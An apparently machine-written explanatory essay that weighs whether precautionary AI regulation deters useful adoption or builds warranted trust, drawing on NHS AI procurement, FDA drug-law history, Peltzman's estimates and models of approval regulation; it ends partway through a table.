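# Does early precautionary regulation of AI deter useful adoption or build warranted trust?

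## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

Precautionary regulation means rules that restrict or check a technology before its harms are well established. Several governments have written such rules for artificial intelligence (AI), such as the European Union's AI Act, and people disagree about how they affect AI use. Critics say the rules keep people away from useful tools, while defenders say they give people good reason to use tools they would otherwise avoid. A third group thinks strictness matters less than whether firms and users can tell what the rules require and when they will apply.

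When a hospital buys software to read scans, regulation can both deter the purchase and build warranted trust in the product. In July 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England launched a £21 million fund to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of its 124 acute hospital organisations. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the twelve regional networks that bought the software. Suppliers could bid only after showing that they met the requirements of the medical device regulator, data protection law and a national cyber-security scheme. The buyers had some need of this screening, because each network received between four and nine bids and some members of the selection panels doubted their own ability to tell the products apart. Without these requirements, a cautious hospital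 might well have bought nothing.

Rules slowed the same buyers down after they had made their choice. Each hospital organisation ran its own data and patient-safety approvals, often on its own forms, and some of the committees seldom met. The programme's planners expected first use in December 2023. The software was running in 24 of the 66 organisations by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. Incompatible computer systems, winter workloads and complaints from losing bidders also caused delays, so the rules account for only part of the lost time. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports how long data approvals alone took at five NHS hospitals that set out to install software for finding spinal fractures on existing CT scans. Data approval took between 5 and 13 months from contract signing, and one hospital withdrew. All five wanted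 a data protection impact assessment, but the rest of the paperwork differed between hospitals.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Ex ante rules apply before anyone sells or uses a product. Ex post rules, such as liability, apply after harm occurs. The conditions on NHS suppliers were ex ante; a lawsuit by a patient whose tumour the software missed would be ex post. The main kinds of rule in the AI debate are these:

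- premarket review, in which a regulator examines a product before a firm may sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical AI;
- disclosure, which obliges a firm to tell buyers or the public how it tested a product, for example, or that a machine is answering them;
- liability, which makes a firm or a user pay for harm;
- bans on a product or on a particular use of it;
- regulatory sandboxes, in which selected firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

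The legal economist Steven Shavell made the classic comparison of the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice depends on four things: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. In a formal model published the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that using both generally works better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and liability deters less when a firm can escape suit or go bankrupt.

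*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) sets out the case that rules made in advance can prevent harm, whereas lawsuits only compensate for it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even elaborate advance checks cannot catch harms that appear only once people use an AI system, so the law needs good remedies afterwards. The alternative to an early rule is usually liability, which also deters people.

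A chilling effect occurs when people give up useful activity because of a rule or the fear of one, even if the rule does not forbid that activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, quote an example from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If penalties are heavy and courts make mistakes, some people will stop driving altogether, although nobody wanted to discourage driving. The penalty in this example comes after the event. Doctors who use AI may be in a similar position today. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

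### Trust, use and the four cases

Adoption is the use of a tool by people or firms, not its invention, launch or approval. *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues, 2025) defines it more loosely, to include a user's acceptance of a technology as well as the decision to take it up. Acceptance is easier to survey than use, but it is weaker evidence.

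*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as believing that it will keep to some "contract", a stated thing it is supposed to do, and accepting the risk if it fails. Trust is therefore only at issue when the user has something to lose. A system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, so people may trust a system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

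Warranted trust is reliance that the system's real performance justifies. Jacovi and Miller propose a causal test for it, which is whether trust would fall if someone made the system worse. A doctor who relies on a tool because its screen looks professional would rely on it just as much if it got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the tool happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates warranted trust from merely appropriate trust, which may match a system's quality without being caused by it. By the same test, an official approval gives users warranted trust only to the extent that regulators withhold approval from bad products.

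An experiment with radiologists described by Sánchez shows why a rise in trust is not in itself a success. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which established the system's credibility, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had faked the AI and set its error rate far above that of products in clinical use, so little can be inferred about ordinary practice from the size of the drop, but it is clear enough that these readers would have done better with less trust.

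What counts, then, is the match between the quality of a tool and what people do with it.

| | People use it | People refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Good tool | Benefit; trust is warranted | Lost benefit; distrust is unwarranted |
| Bad tool | Harm or waste; trust is unwarranted | Harm avoided; distrust is warranted |

AI-supported breast screening in Sweden is an example of useful adoption. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary reading of their scans. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

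According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* gives an example of warranted distrust. Radiologists who had been cautiously willing to use a tool lost confidence in it after seeing its false positives and low sensitivity.

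A good tool that people refuse is the hardest of the four to document, because the benefit never happens. A trial of 50 physicians, also in Sánchez's review, may be an example. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

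Total adoption can mislead because it counts good and bad tools alike. Suppose 100 hospitals use a scan-reading tool, and 60 have a good one while 40 have a bad one. A new rule removes most of the bad products, and afterwards 65 hospitals use a good tool and 5 use a bad one. Total adoption has fallen by 30 hospitals, but five more hospitals use a good tool.

Three of the four cases are possible outcomes in a formal model by Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026). *Trust or Check?* defines trust as a user's choice to check on a developer less often, and treats adoption as a separate choice. Users decide whether to use a system and how often to pay for checking it, while developers either pay for safety or risk a penalty. Wide use of safe systems is a stable outcome if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. If the penalty is lower, unsafe systems can stay in wide use as long as they leave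 users slightly better off. If unsafe systems do users net harm, the market can settle into a state where developers offer unsafe products and nobody adopts them.

In this model, universal refusal of a safe system is never stable, because users would gain by switching to it. But Bashir and colleagues leave out information asymmetry, where the seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. A real hospital may refuse a good tool for years because it cannot tell that the tool is good, or because a rule forbids the purchase.

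### Four outcomes and the word "early"

People who argue about regulation and "innovation" often treat four outcomes as one: the invention of a tool, its entry into the market, its use, and the benefit from its use. A tool can easily reach one of these stages without reaching the next. In the networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied, sixteen suppliers bid and the networks chose products from two, so the other fourteen had reached the market without winning a user there.

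Use can likewise fail to bring benefit. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, had AI move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days at five NHS hospital organisations. Across 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without the AI queue. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that hospitals lacked the capacity to act on faster reports. Counting the hospitals that use this function as successes would therefore be misleading, because their patients were not clearly scanned or diagnosed sooner.

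A rule can lower one of these outcomes and raise another. For example, costly premarket review may keep small firms out of the market but make hospitals more willing to use the products that pass. Patent data are therefore weak evidence about use, and they are unreliable even as evidence about invention. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) note in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* that patent counts vary by industry and that research spending may partly reflect the cost of compliance.

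"Early" also has more than one meaning. A rule can be early because few people use the technology and its designs are still changing, because no one has yet shown harm, or because the regulator lacks the expertise to write it well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes critics who want to postpone AI rules until regulators know more. Their objection is about expertise, so it is weaker when an experienced agency regulates a new product.

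The sepsis alert shows how far these meanings can differ. If a law requiring an outside test had passed the day before the independent results appeared, it would have come late in the product's spread but before there was proof that the product worked badly. Waiting for evidence of harm also assumes that somebody is looking for it. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the overall error rate.

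### Reading the effect of a rule from data

Nobody can observe the same hospitals in the same year with and without a rule. Comparing them before and after the rule is a poor substitute, because AI use would have changed anyway. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. In an invented example, two regions have 100 hospitals each, and only one, North, introduces a review requirement for scan-reading AI.

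| Hospitals using the tool | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (rule) | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| South (no rule) | 18 | 36 | +18 |

The estimated effect is (30 − 20) − (36 − 18) = −8. North's gain of ten users looks healthy on its own, but it is eight fewer than expected given South's growth.

The method works only if, without the rule, the averages in both groups would have changed by the same amount, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes as the parallel trends assumption. Under that assumption, North would have gone from 20 to 38 without the rule. If its hospitals had older computers and would have gained only ten users anyway, the rule had no effect and the −8 comes from the difference in computers.

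Anticipation effects are changes people make before a rule starts because they know it is coming. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, cite insurers in Pennsylvania that appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Suppose North announced its rule well ahead and six hospitals put off buying. Without the rule or its announcement, North would have started at 26 and reached 44, so the full loss is 14 hospitals, but the calculation shows only eight. If six hospitals had instead bought early to beat the deadline, North would have gone from 14 to 32 without the rule or its announcement, and the true loss would be only two.

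Piccininni and colleagues conclude that an analyst has to choose between studying the effect of the decision to regulate and the effect of the rule's entry into force. To test whether regulation deters adoption, the analyst should study the decision, since fear of a rule can begin when it is announced. That effect is hard to isolate in practice. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) warns that when two groups already diverge before the start date, the cause may be anticipation, trends that were never parallel, or both.

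Selection bias arises when the cases an analyst sees differ from the missing ones in a way that affects the result. Two of the twelve NHS networks did not take part in Ramsay and colleagues' research. One had joined the programme late, and the other was having severe trouble getting the software to work, which is exactly the kind of experience researchers studying delays need to see. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen raise the same worry about start-ups, since researchers mostly observe the firms that survived. The problem is worst for chilling effects, because a tool that nobody built leaves no record.

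Random assignment deals with much of this, and the Swedish and English trials used it to test tools, but governments hardly ever assign laws at random. Rules also seldom change alone, as Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen observe. The NHS programme combined the supplier checks with the £21 million, so comparing the 66 funded hospital organisations with the other 58 would measure the effect of the checks and the money together.

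## The case that early rules deter useful experiments

Critics of early rules start with the burden of proof. Under a strict precautionary rule, a developer must show that a new product is safe before anyone may use it. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, would instead let people try new technologies and business models by default, with governments dealing with problems as they appear. Anyone who wanted to stop an experiment in advance would have to show why.

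Thierer, a policy analyst, prefers education, social pressure and existing law to advance restrictions, but he accepts such restrictions where the harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples are the limits on owning uranium and bazookas.

Governments and companies now make similar arguments about AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That July, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to delay the main duties of its AI Act by two years. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe an order President Trump signed in late 2025, which set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. *Law Proofing the Future*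 (2026) makes a milder complaint, that legislating for new technology is sometimes sensible but more often the instinct to do it "outruns its justification".

In Europe, this argument draws heavily on a September 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected especially to laws that dictate business practices in advance, and he cited a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to investment.

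A survey like that shows that firms dislike regulation, but not how much they would invest without it. Draghi also blamed fragmented national markets and a shortage of venture capital. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen say most start-ups fail because of money problems, weak demand or inexperienced leaders. Europe was behind the United States in technology long before the AI Act, although critics often blame European rules for the region's small share of the world's AI computing capacity, about 5%.

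### Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle

Sunstein (2003) argues more generally, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Under that form, even a speculative threat to people or nature requires regulation, however expensive. But every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them.

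One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A proposed stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives. But the expense might have led people to give up the local supply and dig private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. Drug approval raises the same difficulty. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them, so a regulator cannot decide how long to test drugs just by resolving to be careful.

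Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel a loss from the status quo more keenly than a forgone gain, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind.

The argument supports Thierer only in part. If inaction has risks too, allowing something by default needs as much justification as forbidding it. Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle, under which a lack of proof does not justify refusing inexpensive precautions. He also largely approves of the European Commission's 2000 guidance, which told regulators to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. The AI Act bans a short list of uses and imposes duties on others, so it differs considerably from the version he attacks.

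### How a rule stops a useful tool

The critics' more practical case rests on four mechanisms. The first is fixed costs, which a firm pays in full however little it sells. Suppose developers could launch 100 AI tools, with expected profits spread evenly from zero to €1 million and totalling €50 million. A new rule then adds €200,000 of testing and paperwork to each tool. Developers abandon the 20 tools they expected to earn less than this. Those tools would have made €100,000 each on average, so the lost profit is only €2 million. Developers launch the other 80 and pay €16 million in compliance costs.

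On these figures, the missing tools are a small part of the total cost. But profit measures only what sellers gain, and users may gain more. If users would have gained €5 for every €1 of profit, losing those 20 tools would cost them another €10 million. The least profitable products can also be very valuable to a few people. Seidman points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that a firm may never recover the cost of approval for a drug that treats a rare disease.

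The same €200,000 is 20% of annual sales for a firm that sells €1 million a year, and 0.02% for one that sells €1 billion. The best evidence that this difference matters comes from American drug regulation. From 1938, firms had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that a drug worked. It gave the FDA control over human trials and ended the automatic approval of drugs the agency had not objected to within 60 days.

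Seidman reports that the drug manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages in its application for one drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were different kinds of drug, so the law does not explain all of the growth in paperwork.

The number of firms launching at least one new drug in the United States fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71, according to Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*. The four largest firms' share of innovation, measured by sales of new drugs, doubled from 24% to 49%, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used British trends as a control and found that FDA rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American firms, while the largest apparently benefited. Lighter rules seem to have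 the opposite effect. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found more new technology after the FDA deregulated some established types of medical device, with the largest increases among smaller and less experienced firms.

The second mechanism is delay. Even if a regulator eventually approves every good product and rejects every bad one, users have to wait for the good ones. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, using admittedly crude data, that the FDA's average approval time for a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new heart and circulation drugs. FDA staff told Seidman that a single reviewer, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had been able to block them.

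Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. He also notes that people waiting for approval turn to substitutes outside the FDA's control, some of them unsafe or useless. Doctors without an approved diagnostic tool might likewise put their cases into a general-purpose chatbot.

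The third mechanism is lost knowledge. Other developers can learn from a trial even when it fails, so society loses more than the sponsor's potential profit when a trial is abandoned. Thierer takes this point from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called the demand for proof in advance "trial without error". Developers can't find out how something will turn out if they must know the result before trying it. Existing hazards also continue in the meantime. For example, radiologists at a hospital that refuses to try a scan-reading tool still miss tumours.

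But people learn from a trial only if somebody measures the results. Before 1962, American firms could hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision. About 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way and gave the drug to some 20,000 patients. According to Seidman, such use was sometimes extremely casual, and much of the evidence that firms sent to the FDA amounted to testimonials. The 1962 amendments required well-controlled studies, which probably made experiments fewer but more informative. American hospitals made a similar mistake with the sepsis alert.

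Fourth, rules written early tend to fit the first products, because regulators can study only the designs that exist. A later product that works differently must either copy the earlier designs or wait for the rule to change. Draghi cites the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some leading models had already passed that threshold when he wrote.

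Established firms also have reason to keep such rules, because they have already paid to comply and new competitors have not. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that regulators cannot gather enough knowledge to get complex rules right and that they tend to favour well-connected incumbents. Thierer cites the taxi commissions that tried to keep out Uber and Lyft. Thomas's finding that the largest drug companies gained fits this argument, because part of their gain came from weaker competition, but it does not show that they lobbied for the rules.

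### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the cost of the 1962 amendments. He modelled how the number of new drugs had responded to demand between 1948 and 1962, and used the model to predict how many new drugs would have been launched after 1962 without the law. Actual launches fell well short of the prediction, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

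Peltzman then valued the effects by what buyers would pay. In Seidman's summary, lower spending on ineffective drugs saved consumers about $100 million a year. The reduced flow of drugs and information cost them $300–400 million, and weaker competition about $50 million. That leaves a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

The saving is small because Peltzman found little sign of waste before 1962. He reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors about new drugs, demand would have fallen as the doctors gained experience with them, but it had hardly changed four years after launch.

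At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales do not measure medical worth, and cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should rarely use it. This is a serious problem for Peltzman's method, which counts a drug as good if demand for it stays steady. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients may never discover that a drug is useless, because many of them would have recovered anyway. Ratings by three groups of experts gave Peltzman some independent support, since they suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Even so, his $100 million estimate could easily be too low.

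The other main criticism is that Peltzman's model left out several possible causes of the decline, as Grabowski and colleagues point out. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries, thalidomide may have made firms and doctors more cautious, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. All of these would have affected Britain too, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry produced for its research money. The table converts their figures into research spending per new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars.

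| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, spending per drug rose about sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain, so the American increase was about twice what the British trend would predict. In more careful versions of the calculation, regulation multiplied the cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total rise.

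The comparison is less secure because the British baseline covers only two years. But the method probably understates the effect, because Britain also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963 and its firms had to meet American requirements to sell in the United States. British costs jumped after 1971, when Britain adopted its own proof requirement.

Peltzman's critics were right that he blamed the law for too much. But a doubling of costs is still a large effect, and his claim that the amendments held back new drugs still holds. His claim that consumers lost overall is much weaker, because it depends on his estimate of how many useless drugs they had been buying.

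### Why nobody counts the missing products

At the same hearings, Nelson challenged Peltzman to "name one, just one significant drug entity" that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but he was not a pharmacologist and would not vouch for any particular drug. When he explained that much of the loss consisted of drugs nobody had developed, Nelson replied that he therefore had no case.

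Officials face the same imbalance. Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, but that there had been too many hearings criticising approvals to count. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify to Congress, while those who might have recovered with a drug that does not exist have no way of knowing it.

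The pharmacologist William Wardell identified drugs that were on sale in Britain but missing from the United States. In 1974 an FDA director who appeared with him at a hearing withdrew the agency's earlier denials of a lag in drug availability. The same method would work for an AI tool that is on sale in one region but unavailable in another. It cannot identify tools that nobody built, so critics of regulation can imagine the benefits of those tools and defenders can ignore them.

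### Harmful products among the missing

Defenders reply that some of the missing products should have been kept off the market. Practolol is an awkward example for Peltzman, because Britain withdrew it in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. In the more famous case of thalidomide, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the American market because she thought its testing was inadequate. However, she did so under the 1938 law, so the case supports safety checks more than it supports the proof of effectiveness that Congress later required. It also supports the new controls on trials, since ten babies in the United States were born with deformities to mothers who had taken the experimental tablets.

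In the fixed-cost example, if four of the 20 abandoned tools would each have done €1 million of damage, the €200,000 charge prevents €4 million of damage, twice the forgone profit. But the charge removes tools that earn little, whether or not they are dangerous, and the maker of a harmful tool with high sales can afford it. The defenders' reply therefore holds for rules whose tests catch bad products, but not for rules that mostly generate paperwork.

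Critics of regulation disagree about rare disasters. Thierer lists "highly improbable" harms among those that generally do not justify precaution. Kidd thinks that improbable but enormous harms may require rules in advance, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent them and no payment afterwards could fully compensate the victims. But Kidd also warns that if such harms automatically justify regulation, advocates will find one in whatever they already wanted to regulate. The disagreement matters a great deal for any AI system that could do widespread and permanent damage, but hardly at all for a scan-reading tool, whose errors are frequent enough to count and which a hospital can switch off.

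## The case that early rules make adoption possible

Before buying a scan-reading tool, a hospital usually knows much less about it than the developer does. The hospital can switch off a bad tool, but only after finding out that it is bad. Defenders of early rules start from this gap in knowledge. A careful buyer who cannot judge quality will often buy nothing, so a rule that makes quality visible could increase AI use even though it adds to costs.

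### The market for lemons

The argument goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which explains why a nearly new car sells for much less than a new one. Owners learn over time whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons.

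The whole market can disappear this way. In Akerlof's example, with money amounts added, cars are worth anything from nothing to €2,000 to their owners, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of €1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than €1,000, which are worth €500 to them on average and €750 to buyers, so nobody buys. At €600, the averages fall to €300 for owners and €450 for buyers. No cars sell at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concludes that dishonest sellers do harm by driving out honest business as well as by cheating their customers.

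Unlike someone selling a car, a software developer can sell a good tool cheaply and still have it, so good tools need not leave the market when prices fall. But developers have less reason to make them good. If hospitals pay the same for a carefully tested tool as for a careless one, the careful developer earns nothing extra for the money spent on testing. The NHS panel members who doubted their ability to tell products apart were in roughly the position of Akerlof's buyers.

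### How required tests create confidence

Sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of their goods, but a developer of medical AI may not know how well its product will work in hospitals where it has never run. It would then have little to disclose. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models a market with this kind of uncertainty, in which nobody knows a product's true quality, although the firm has a better estimate than the regulator.

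The working paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), models a firm that has one product and can run up to two tests on it. Each test costs money and has a public result, success or failure. The firm then withdraws the product or submits it to a regulator, who can veto its sale. The firm gains from selling the product whatever its quality, while the regulator wants quality above a threshold.

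Suppose the firm's stronger products start with a record equivalent to three successes in seven trials, and its weaker products with one equivalent to two in seven. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 44%. Without a regulator, the firm would sell both kinds untested, because tests cost money and don't improve the product. The regulator's veto forces it to test. One success raises the estimate for a stronger product from 43% to 50%, which is enough. A weaker product needs two successes, which raise its estimate from 29% to just over 44%. The regulator sees the test results but not whether a product is stronger or weaker, so it sometimes approves weaker products and rejects stronger ones.

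The other half of the model is about buyers, who use one product at a time, learn from experience how good it is, and lose something if they abandon it. Tests reduce their uncertainty about approved products, so they adopt good products more readily and switch sooner to a better or cheaper one. In the model, this happens even if the review barely improves the quality of products on sale, and even if buyers care only about average results.

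The result depends on the cost of switching. If a hospital could drop a tool for nothing, doubt might even make a new tool more attractive, because the hospital could try it and keep it only if it turned out well. For hospital software, which can take a year to install, costly switching is a realistic assumption. Some of the others are less so:

- The tests are unbiased, and the firm can neither predict nor hide their results.
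- The regulator demands higher quality than the firm would choose for itself.
- Buyers learn the results at no cost and interpret them without bias.
- Only one firm deals with the regulator, and neither of them adjusts to how buyers are likely to react.
- No product causes sudden, severe harm.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that doctors often do not learn of published trial results, or learn of them through advertising. They also say that the confidence effect disappears if people think the regulator is careless, fooled by firms or colluding with them. A distrusted regulator can still keep bad products out, but its approval does not bring good ones extra users. Because the model leaves out many of the costs of review, it cannot show that review is worthwhile.

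The theory can be tested by asking whether people use more or less of a product after regulation begins, as Carpenter does in *Approval Regulation*, a set of slides on the same work. If the theory is right, demand should grow by more than supply falls. The best support he cites there is research by the economist Marc Law, who found that Americans consumed more of certain foods after their states began to regulate them. Those states set quality standards and tested products in laboratories but did not require approval before sale, so the case only partly matches approval regulation.

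Carpenter also cites a federal review in the 1960s and 1970s that removed hundreds of drug products whose makers had not shown they worked. In his view, this made room in the market for better psychiatric drugs, including tricyclic antidepressants. But American doctors were already prescribing tricyclics before the review began, so the timing doesn't fit his account well.

### How good the review has to be

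Much depends on the regulator's accuracy, as a simple example shows. Suppose that of every 100 AI tools, 60 are good and would each bring a hospital 10 units of benefit, while 40 are bad and would each do 20 units of harm. A hospital that can't tell which are which can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 from adopting one, so a careful hospital refuses them all, including the 60 good ones.

Careful and weak reviews both pass 95% of good tools, but a careful review passes 20% of bad ones, while a weak review passes 90%.

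| | Good tools on sale | Bad tools on sale | Average value of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60 | 40 | −2 |
| Careful review | 57 | 8 | +6.3 |
| Weak review | 57 | 36 | −1.6 |

The careful review takes 35 tools off the market and makes the other 65 worth buying. Hospitals go from using none of the tools to using 65, and gain 410 in total, minus the cost of the review. After the weak review, a hospital that knows the pass rates still refuses to buy. A hospital that accepts the label without question buys and loses 1.6 on average. Adoption rises in that case too, but the trust behind it is unwarranted. With these payoffs, a review that passes 95% of good tools must stop at least 29% of bad ones for its approval to be a reason to buy.

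In this example, a review can increase adoption only if fewer than two-thirds of the tools are good to begin with, because otherwise hospitals would buy without one. If 90 of the 100 tools were good, a blind purchase would be worth +7, and a careful review would reduce the number of tools in use from 100 to about 88. The review would still raise the total benefit from 700 to 815, but hospitals and developers together would be worse off if it cost more than 1.15 per tool.

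This is why Peltzman's claim that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective matters so much to both sides. Buyers do not need a regulator's encouragement if AI tools are as good as he thought drugs were, but many do if the tools are more like the sepsis alert. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI tools in general that are ineffective, though economists have estimated the value of premarket tests for heart stents.

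### The European Commission's claim

The European Commission linked trust to adoption before it proposed the AI Act. Its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) listed slower uptake, caused by a lack of trust among businesses and citizens, as one of the problems the new law should solve.

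The same document answers the complaint that fixed costs hurt small firms most. It acknowledges that a small developer of a high-risk system would pay about as much to comply as a large one, but predicts that small firms would gain more from general trust in AI because large companies can also rely on their brands. It also argues against exempting small suppliers of high-risk systems, since a small software firm can reach millions of people and an exemption could undermine trust in the whole market.

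Article 1 of the AI Act now includes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. The European Commission says on its website that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

So far this is a prediction, because the main duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. They cover matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and will apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The 2021 assessment put the cost of compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, plus 2–5% for verification. It did not estimate the extra uptake, so we cannot tell from its figures whether the trust is worth the cost.

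The Act also differs from the review in Carpenter and colleagues' model because developers assess their own compliance for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and the authorities step in once a product is on the market. Carpenter suggests in his slides that removing products quickly can substitute for a veto. If so, the Act's effect on confidence will depend on how fast national authorities find and withdraw bad systems.

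Some organisations outside the Commission share its view. *Building Trustworthy AI*, published by the EIT, an EU innovation body, describes trust as Europe's competitive advantage and the Act's principles as emerging "market requirements". The Big Data Value Association (BDVA), which represents companies and research institutes, is more guarded. Its *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (2025) says the EU could set global standards but warns that leading on regulation does not guarantee leading the market.

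The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026) argues that the EU is putting its "trust-based approach" at risk by simplifying the rules, particularly by weakening firms' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The EU weakened that duty anyway in July, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Firms must support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to aim for a sufficient level of it. The regulation's preamble cites the burden on smaller firms. The think tank has a point, because a label can mislead a buyer who does not know what the review covered.

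### Users who trust or check

Buyers can also check products themselves, at a cost. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, where trust means checking less often, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer's product is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others check every round and drop a product that proves unsafe. A fourth group starts the same way but, after three safe rounds, checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth group becomes distrustful after three unsafe rounds and rarely checks again.

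The table gives average payoffs per round for one simulated case. The user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 from each adoption, spends 0.5 on safety, and loses only 0.1 as a penalty for an unsafe product. The user loses 0.5 for each check.

| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product |
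|---|---|---|---|---|
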